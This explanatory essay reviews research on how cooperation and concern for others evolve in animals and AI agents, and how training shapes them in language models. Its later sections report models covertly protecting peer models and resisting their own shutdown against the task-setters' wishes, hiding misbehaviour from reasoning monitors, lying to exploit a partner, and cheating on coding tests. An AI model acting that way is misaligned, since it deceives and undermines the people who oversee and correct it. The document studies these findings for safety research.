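Designers usually decide whether an artificial agent values what happens to others. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved this trait instead. Their agents learned by reinforcement within games, as animals learn during their lives, while selection slowly changed what the agents found rewarding.

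Agents from a population of 50 played two games in groups of five. One was the river-cleaning game *Cleanup*, and the other was *Harvest*, in which agents must leave some apples so that more will grow. Each agent had one network that chose its actions and a much smaller one that produced an extra, inner reward. The small network received all five players' recent earnings as input, so the inner reward could rise, fall or stay the same when others earned more. Selection was based on apples collected minus penalties and didn't count the inner reward.

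Evolution helped little when groups were random and each agent had a separate reward network. In *Cleanup*, these agents did no better than agents without an inner reward, whose total earnings fell to about zero. In *Harvest*, they did only moderately better. This is what the theory predicts when σ is 0.

Wang and colleagues then grouped agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative. In *Cleanup*, for example, they ranked agents by how much time they had spent cleaning. Agents with evolved inner rewards now cooperated well, but agents without them did no better than before, probably because each agent still learned selfishly within the game, faster than selection could act.

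Cooperation also succeeded in random groups when all five players in a game used the same reward network and that network was selected on the group's total earnings. The networks that chose the actions still competed on individual earnings. Sharing a reward network has the same effect as complete relatedness, because every benefit to another player counts toward the shared network's score.

The reward that evolved in *Cleanup* was fairly simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as making other agents' rewards rewarding in themselves. *Harvest* seemed to need a more complicated reward, perhaps to stop others from taking too many apples. These agents come closer to concern for others than agents that cooperate only to increase their own earnings, because they learn to pursue others' success as an end. But they could see everyone's earnings exactly, and the experiment didn't test whether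 they would help in an unfamiliar game.

### A built-in dislike of inequality

Wang and colleagues compared their evolved rewards with one that Edward Hughes and colleagues had designed in 2018. Hughes's team borrowed an idea from behavioural economics, that people dislike having less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike having more. For two players with payoffs r₁ and r₂, the first player's reward becomes

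r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0),

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Agents with rewards of this kind cooperated better in *Cleanup* and *Harvest* than ordinary learners did. The shared reward networks later matched their performance without anyone choosing the weights by hand.

In the donation game, if the partner gives, keeping puts a player 4 points ahead, so giving is better when β is above 1/4. If the partner keeps, giving puts the player 4 points behind, so keeping is always better. A dislike of inequality therefore produces conditional cooperation, as the satisfaction from mutual giving did in the first example.

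A dislike of inequality also differs from concern for others, since it led some of the agents trained by Mohamed and colleagues to fire at each other.

It is doubtful that other animals dislike inequality. In a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape for the same task. But a monkey that sees a grape may refuse cucumber because it hopes for a grape, whether or not another monkey gets one. In 2024 Oded Ritov and colleagues pooled data from 23 studies of 18 species and found no evidence of inequality aversion. Inequality aversion is therefore a poor candidate for a disposition that evolved repeatedly, although it can still be useful to designers.

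### Soares's case that kindness is not inevitable

Nate Soares argues that training is unlikely to produce kindness in AI systems, even if it rewards them for getting on with others. Selection presumably favoured kindness in humans because it helped them form alliances and trust each other. Adopting some of an ally's goals is one way to get these benefits, but an agent could also build a record of honesty, make its reasoning easy to check, or merge with its ally.

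In models of the donation game, altruism, *Homo moralis*, a parochial preference and a taste for mutual giving can all lead two similar players to cooperate. A selfish player who expects to meet the same partner again may cooperate too. If training rewards only cooperation, that reward does not favour concern for others over other motives for cooperating.

Soares also argues that human kindness depends on many details that another kind of mind would probably fill in differently, such as how much of another's goals to adopt, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to resent. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says it plausibly mattered that early humans had limited ability to deceive each other and to track how closely they were related. The book's supplement describes hypothetical aliens that could calculate relatedness precisely.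 They might form alliances based on shared genes or explicit agreements and never develop a general warmth that could extend to anyone.

Research on preference evolution suggests that some of these details are less arbitrary than Soares implies. Assortment determines the degree of morality, and in the teamwork model, the interaction between partners' efforts determines how much weight each puts on the other's interests. But assortment and this interaction both depend on the environment, so a training environment unlike the human past should produce different values. When partners are matched at random and can't see each other's preferences, the stable degrees of morality and concern for others are both zero.

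Limited intelligence may also have helped kindness evolve. The supplement suggests that humans use feelings to do many things that a more capable mind could do by explicit reasoning. An ancestor who could not tell when cheating was safe might have done better by simply caring about friends. A system that can tell has less need for this shortcut.

Even if training produced some kindness, Soares doubts that it would survive once a system began to examine its own goals. For example, a system might notice that it is kind only when it can see a smiling person. A human might resolve this inconsistency by extending the kindness to people out of sight, but the system might drop the kindness instead. The models can't test this, because their agents never revise their own preferences.

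Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, because they judge the change by their current values. An AI system that cared about humans might refuse to delete that concern for the same reason. The reply works if the concern is already central to the system's goals, a condition Sekatskaya states. It works much less well in the case that worries Soares, where a weak or inconsistent kindness conflicts with the system's other goals.

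### The case for convergence

The opposing view is that any successful society will need similar values. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri asks what octopuses would be like if they had invented modern AI. They would have needed computers, factories and a world economy, and therefore cooperation on a huge scale. Viteri expects they would have reasonably human values by then. He compares this to how separately trained neural networks often learn the same concepts, such as detectors for curves in images, and argues that values are built from concepts.

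Sekatskaya makes a similar argument about norms. A rule against killing members of one's own group is likely to arise in any social species, because groups without it tend to die out. AI systems could inherit such norms from earlier models or discover them, as long as they live in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone.

Soares acknowledges some evidence for convergence. Psychopathy has not taken over the human population, and no simple change to human psychology seems to make people much more successful at reproducing. People can often recognise those who don't really care about them, and avoid making deals with them. Frank makes the same argument, which would carry over to AI systems only if others could recognise their motives as well as people recognise each other's.

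The convergence argument is stronger for cooperation than for concern. Viteri admits that he has not yet shown that large-scale cooperation amounts to human values, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also coordinate very well. A rule against killing group members also doesn't protect outsiders. Chimpanzees live in cooperative groups but kill members of neighbouring groups, and Wang and Wu's parochial players value only their own type.

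Timing is another problem, because Viteri expects most of the pressure towards kindness to act only after AI systems are powerful enough to destroy people. He therefore thinks researchers must make sure that AI becomes wise before it becomes powerful.

### Do designers have to supply social drives?

Viteri also argues that an AI system's training matters more than its architecture, so developers could try to raise it somewhat as parents raise a child. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning systems, objected in a discussion of the essay that children play with others mainly because their brains contain a drive that makes them want to. He imagined a chess program that wanders around a loving family's home until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. It would share a child's surroundings but learn only about chess.

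Byrnes concludes that for an agent to care about others, its reward has to contain something like a drive for kindness. Having other agents around is not enough, because a learner can treat them as useful parts of its environment. People learn to use and repair pocket calculators without becoming attached to them, and brewers keep yeast healthy without feeling kindness towards it.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues mostly support Byrnes. Playing with others didn't make ordinary learners cooperate, and an inner reward for others' success evolved only when selection favoured rewards that helped others. Byrnes accepts that this kind of evolution could create social drives, but thinks developers are unlikely to use it, because each step requires a whole round of training and people can write effective rewards themselves.

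The simulated fish learned to seek company from a reward for surprise, so not every social preference needs a social drive. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger for concern about others' welfare than for seeking their company. It also applies to systems that learn from reward in a brain-like way. Byrnes takes no position on whether language models could acquire kindness by imitating people.

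## Tame animals, human text and the training of language models

Animal breeders have changed social dispositions without knowing how to build a social drive. They breed from the animals that behave well, and whatever makes those animals behave well becomes more common. Developers of language models do something similar when they reward answers that people approve of, but they start with a model that has already learned from human text how people treat one another.

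### What the fox breeders selected

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness. Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued it after he died. They started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and the team scored its tameness at seven or eight months old. Only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. The foxes had little other contact with people, so differences in tameness would come mainly from their genes.

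By the sixth generation, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters, as dogs do. Trut reported in 1999 that such pups made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth, and that the figure had since reached 70–80%.

Breeders predict this kind of change with the formula

R = h²S.

Here S is how far the chosen parents' average score exceeds the population's, h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from inherited differences, and R is the improvement in the next generation's average. Trut put h² for the foxes' response to people at about 0.35, so parents that scored 1 point above average would have pups that scored about 0.35 above it. The formula doesn't depend on why an animal scores well. A fox might accept a hand because it was less afraid, less aggressive or more attracted to people.

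The tame foxes do seem to have become less fearful. After 12 generations, they had little more than half as much stress hormone in their blood as ordinary farm foxes. Nobody had selected them for following human pointing, but in 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues found that tame fox pups did this as well as dog puppies, and better than fox pups from an unselected line. So selection on visible behaviour can change an animal's internal state and its behaviour in other situations. The experiment doesn't show that tame foxes care about people's welfare, because the selection test never gave a fox the chance to help a person when doing so would leave the fox worse off.

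### The disputed domestication syndrome

The foxes' looks changed too. Trut reported that about 12% of the tame line had a white patch on the forehead, compared with fewer than 1% of ordinary farm foxes. Many domesticated mammals have some combination of patchy coats, floppy ears, curly tails and short snouts, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. In 2014 Adam Wilkins, Richard Wrangham and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the syndrome has a single cause, involving neural crest cells in the embryo. These cells give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands, which help drive the fear response. Selection for tameness might reduce the supply of neural crest cells, with patches and short snouts as side effects.

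Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the evidence in 2019. They traced the Siberian foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes there, some with white patches, decades before Belyaev began his experiment. Lord's team also found little evidence that other domesticated species share the full set of traits. Defenders of the syndrome replied that a species need not have every trait and that several became more common as the Siberian foxes became tamer.

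The dispute is mostly about physical traits and does not cast doubt on the change in behaviour. But if the founders came from stock that people had already bred and handled for generations, the experiment is weaker evidence about how fast selection can tame a wild animal. Even if the syndrome is real, it would be a case of deep homology, because the species that show it inherited the same embryonic cells, those of the neural crest. An AI system has no neural crest, so there is no reason to expect the same side effects.

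Selection against aggression might also occur without a breeder. In 2012 Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham argued that bonobos domesticated themselves. In their account, bonobos had more reliable food than chimpanzees, so females could stay together and form alliances, and aggressive males then fathered fewer young. Later field data fit this poorly. Maud Mouginot and colleagues reported in 2024 that male bonobos were aggressive towards each other more often than male chimpanzees were, and that the more aggressive males in both species mated more.

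Wrangham proposes a similar history for humans, in which groups killed their most violent men over many generations. He argues that this reduced hot-tempered aggression but not planned aggression, since the killings took planning. If he is right, selection by a group can produce individuals who are calm in everyday company but still capable of organised violence.

### Approval as selection

Training on human approval also selects conduct that judges can see. The usual method rewards the model for answers that judges would prefer and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the best policy under these two pressures when there are two possible actions. Let f₀ be the probability of one action before training, f its probability afterwards and Δ the extra reward it earns over the other action. Their formula can be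 written as

f/(1 − f) = f₀/(1 − f₀) × e^(kΔ),

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. The replicator equation gives the same result for two types whose payoffs differ by Δ, with time in place of k. In this idealised case, training on approval is equivalent to a period of natural selection among the things the model might already have done. An action that starts at 10% reaches 50% if e^(kΔ) is 9.

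As in breeding, the outcome of training depends on the tendencies present at the start. Suppose a model starts with a 20% tendency to be considerate everywhere, a 20% tendency to be considerate only where judges can check, and a 60% tendency to be careless. Judges can't tell the first two apart, so suppose their approval multiplies the weight of both by 9. The shares become 43%, 43% and 14%. Carelessness is now much rarer, but the two kinds of considerate conduct are still equally common. A real network is not a mixture of separate characters, so training could also favour one kind over the other, for example because it is easier to learn.

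The fox breeders had an advantage over AI developers, because a young fox presumably can't work out that it is being tested and hide its fear. A language model may be able to tell when someone is checking its work. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

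### Dispositions copied from text

A language model first learns from text by people who faced social pressures, such as the risk of losing a friend or partner, so it can reproduce their behaviour without having faced those pressures itself.

Learning social dispositions from human text is closer to inheritance than to convergent evolution. If a model trained on human text returns favours, that does not show that reciprocity arises a second time under similar conditions, just as a child who learns manners from a parent has not invented them. Besides kindness, the text includes accounts of fraud and revenge, and textbooks that explain why a rational player should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

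Researchers can see what text alone provides by comparing a model that has only learned to predict text with later versions of the same model. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of small open models. Each family had a base version trained only to predict text, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of one version played each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

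One of the games was a three-player donation game in which a giver benefits both of the others. With 40 rounds visible, these were the average rates of giving:

| Total benefit to others per unit given up | Base | Trained on example answers | Trained further on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 53% | 13% | 9% |
| 1.4 | 54% | 14% | 9% |
| 1.1 | 54% | 13% | 9% |

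The base models cooperated far more, but they did so only about half the time, and their rate hardly changed with the payoffs. Some of this cooperation may therefore be near-random choice between two options rather than generosity learned from people. The base models responded more to the payoffs in a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. They volunteered 81% of the time when volunteers had to give up little and 70% when they had to give up a lot.

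Longer memory also reduced cooperation in the trained models. Averaged over the six games with two options, showing the models 40 rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 after training on example answers, and 11 after the further training. Most of the change appeared before the models received any reward, so reward is not the only kind of training that can weaken cooperation. The instructions also told the models to pursue a long-run payoff, and the trained versions may simply have been better at treating the game as a contest for points.

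### Current models in social dilemmas

Developers' finished models often defect when told to play for themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot games the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

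The researchers then changed the games so that a selfish player would benefit from cooperating. Repetition and reputation work as they do in animals. The other two changes rely on enforceable commitments. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, they could agree that anyone who keeps must pay the other player 2. A player then does 1 point better by giving than by keeping, whatever the other player does.

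A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan everyone knows in advance. For example, it might give for both players if both delegate, and keep for the one who delegated if only one does. If the other player has delegated, a player gets 2 by delegating too and at most 0 by refusing. If the other player has not delegated, delegating is the same as keeping. A selfish player can therefore delegate without risk.

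The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. In this table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Change to the game | Average payoff | After selection among the models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
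| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection among the models eliminated the cooperation that remained in the unchanged games and made cooperation almost universal where it was profitable, as the animal cases would suggest. Reputation was the least effective mechanism, although in theory it can support full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

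Models mostly explained their choices by appealing to their own payoff and to what a rational player would do. In the one-shot games, almost none of them mentioned trust or the common good. But Tewolde and colleagues had told them to pursue their own points, and a generous person given the same instruction in a board game would also try to win. *CoopEval* is good evidence that models can recognise when cooperation serves their goal, but it reveals little about what they would do for others without such an instruction.

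*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) found much larger differences between models. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, many of them repeated. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small models from OpenAI, but rose from 8% to 57% across Google's. All the developers train on human text, so these differences probably come from later training. They also make it risky to assume that newer models behave like the ones tested.

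The last of the ten rounds is the most informative, because the partner has no later chance to reward or punish what a player does in it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, as we would expect from a player that cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, which is hard to explain as a calculated attempt to influence the partner's future behaviour. It could reflect a general habit of cooperating or, as Affonso acknowledges, a failure to reason about the end of the game.

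A model can also cooperate often without reciprocating. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared how open models treat generous and exploitative partners over 30 rounds. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined later cooperation. Several of these reasoning models reciprocated more after a short reminder to maximise their total gains over all rounds, so they were already able to reciprocate more than they had been doing.

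### What reward does to a cooperative start

A model can start out cooperative, but rewarding it for doing otherwise might change that. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three repeated games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they left out the game's name and called the actions A and B, so that a model couldn't just recall what people have written about the game. One network played both sides, and each side learned only from its own reward.

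All the models began with higher average rewards than two greedy players would get, then drifted to greedy play. Theory predicts this for copies that receive credit only for their own payoffs.

In the other two games, players divided items that they valued differently. In the simpler one, each player could see what the items were worth to both. In the second, *Trust-and-Split*, each player got a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10, and the other valued it at 1. Each player sent one message, then both stated how many coins they wanted. Suppose there are ten coins, and two players who both ask for all of them get five each. They earn 50 and 5 in that round, an average of 27.5. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, the average is 50, and both players benefit over time because each sometimes has the winning hand.

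The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players in these games before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models began badly and went straight to greedy play. In *Trust-and-Split*, the trained models still told each other honestly which hand they held, but they no longer shared the coins and instead asked for all of them.

Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against GPT-5 nano, whose weights stayed fixed. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-5 nano, and its reward rose as GPT-5 nano's fell. It sometimes lied about which hand had won and then made a proposal that favoured itself, which GPT-5 nano accepted. The researchers ran this experiment only once because it was expensive, so it shows that such exploitation can happen but not how often.

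Rewarding both players for their joint total produced full cooperation, but greedy partners then exploited the cooperative models. A method called Advantage Alignment avoided both problems by taking the partner's response into account. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the player's average result in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the player's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

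A₁ + βγP × A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage from the same action, β is a weight that the designers choose, and P is the sum of the player's own past advantages, with older ones counting less.

Suppose that giving has an advantage of −1 for the player and 3 for the partner, and that β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiment. If the previous round went well for the player, with an advantage of 1, then P is 0.9 and the total is

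−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.215,

so training reinforces giving. If the previous round went badly, with an advantage of −1, the total is −2.215 and training discourages giving. The partner's benefit counts in favour of an action after good treatment and against it after bad treatment.

The designers derived this from self-interest, although it looks like gratitude and resentment. They assumed that a partner tends to choose whatever benefits it, so a player gains by making it in the partner's interest to treat the player kindly. The models learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma and something like grim trigger in the simpler dividing game, where they reached 86% of the fully cooperative payoff. In *Trust-and-Split*, six of eight training runs reached high joint rewards. When Piche and colleagues trained new selfish models against the models from those six runs, the new models learned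 to cooperate because exploitation brought no advantage.

These experiments trained models on the games alone. The penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour was zero in the prisoner's dilemma and very small in the other two games. A stronger penalty would presumably preserve more of the initial cooperation, but it would also slow the learning that developers wanted.

### Models that protect other models

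Some models help other AI systems when nothing in their task rewards it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models from six developers. Each had a task that would lead to another model being shut down if done properly. The instructions told the models only about their past dealings with the other model and did not ask them to protect it. All eight at least sometimes acted to protect it, against the wishes of the people who set the task. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative, up to 99% of the time, but also to some extent when it had not. Most of them also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

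The link with past cooperation resembles reciprocity, but the models had nothing to gain from a peer's survival. Their weights did not change during the experiment, so whatever produced the behaviour must have been in place beforehand. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports several explanations the researchers consider possible. The models may have been playing a role suggested by the scenario, or continuing a pattern from their training text, which contains many stories about loyal friends and endangered machines. Safety training may have given them too broad an idea of harm, so that they treated shutting down a model like hurting a person. The models might also have a real motive to preserve other models. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team doesn't know which explanation is right.

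Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour fits the idea that models have an over-broad concept of harm. It tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and harmful, while the other models were more likely to act covertly. But a model playing the part of a loyal colleague might say the same. A useful comparison, which the team had not yet tried, would replace the threatened model with a human employee about to lose their job. If models protected people just as readily, a general reluctance to cause harm would be the better explanation. If they protected only other models, their behaviour would look more like the parochial preferences that can evolve when individuals value only their own kind.

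Outside such staged scenarios, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation risked failing their own tasks to help their peers.

### How learned conduct wears away

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned how to behave, often on tasks where a program checks only whether the work is done. Brennan and colleagues model mathematically how this later training affects what was learned earlier. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, such as not sharing a confidential document. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies of the agent that took that action are copied again.

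All copies face the same outcome at once, which changes what selection favours. Suppose that the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20%. An individual does best by always choosing the task, but a population in which every copy does so dies out the first time conduct is rewarded. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f),

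which is highest at f = 0.8. Selection therefore favours a population that divides its actions in the same proportions as the rewards, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

An agent can learn these proportions by counting. In the simplest version, it starts out undecided, as if it had already seen each action rewarded once. If people have rewarded good conduct in a situation h times and never the task, the probability that it breaks the rule is 1/(h + 2). The agent then moves to an environment that rewards only the task. After n exposures there, the probability is

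(n + 1)/(h + n + 2).

This reaches one half when n = h, so it takes as much contrary experience to reverse the conduct as it took to build it.

The first violation comes much sooner than the reversal. Early on, the chance of a violation at the nth exposure is roughly n/h. Over the first n exposures these chances add up to about n²/(2h), so the probability of no violation by then is about e^(−n²/(2h)). It falls to one half after about √(2h × ln 2) exposures, or 1.18√h. With a hundred times as much good training, the reversal takes a hundred times as many exposures, but the first violation takes only about ten times as many.

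| Memory | Exposures that rewarded good conduct | Task-only exposures until half of actions break the rule | Task-only exposures until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Moves 10% towards each new result | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Moves 10% towards each new result | No limit | 7 | 5 |

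The table covers one decision per exposure. If a hundred copies act at once, the first violation among them comes roughly ten times sooner, again because of the square root. Earlier training gives little protection to an agent that gives more weight to recent experience. In the last row, each task-only exposure moves the agent 10% of the remaining way towards always choosing the task. Since 0.9⁷ is less than one half, seven such exposures reverse any amount of earlier training.

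Brennan and colleagues then tested whether small neural networks behave the same way. They trained networks for 20,000 generations on rewards that stood for human judgments, so that each situation came up about 139 times, and then for 3,000 generations on task completion alone. One type of network learned to predict which action would be rewarded. When trained only on its newest experience, it broke the rules more than 97% of the time after about four task-only exposures per situation, but when it kept training on its whole history, it broke them 12% of the time after 21 exposures, close to the 13% for a counting agent.

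Other networks learned from the rewards for their own actions, as most reinforcement learners do. They moved towards always taking whichever action was rewarded more often, rather than matching the proportions in the environment. When they could practise on their whole history, they kept following the rules throughout the task-only phase. Without that history, they had entirely stopped following the rules within ten exposures. So what a network trains on determines the conduct it learns, and whether that conduct lasts depends on how much of its past the network keeps practising.

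The theory suggests that designers should keep mixing examples of good conduct into later training. They could also build in a prohibition that no experience can change, but then the agent could never learn that the rule was mistaken. Brennan and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on language models, and it leaves out agents that manipulate their judges. It agrees with the direction of the results from Piche and colleagues, whose models lost their initial cooperation when they were trained only on games that rewarded greed.

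### How far character training carries over

Good conduct also has to extend to situations that training did not include, and perfect obedience in training does not guarantee this. In the experiments with small networks, a rule forbade the task action in certain cases, however valuable the task was. Brennan and colleagues then raised the task's value to twice its highest level in training. The networks that predicted rewards broke the rule 8–9% of the time. Those that had learned from rewards for their own actions had obeyed it perfectly within the training range, but now broke it 69–83% of the time. An extra signal marking the forbidden cases raised the rate for one of the predicting networks to 43%.

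Developers of language models try to produce broader dispositions by training character. They write down the traits they want, such as honesty and care for the user, and train the model on examples and feedback based on them. Selecting foxes on one test of tameness also changed how they responded to human pointing, which suggests that character training could work. Bad conduct can spread in the same way. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated safety tests.

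*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training on cases much like those in a test improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas worked better. Its misbehaviour fell almost to zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though the model had to make the choices itself in that test. Stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

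These results make it plausible that a model can learn a disposition, and not just a set of answers, if its training covers the reasons for good conduct. They do not show that this usually happens. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.
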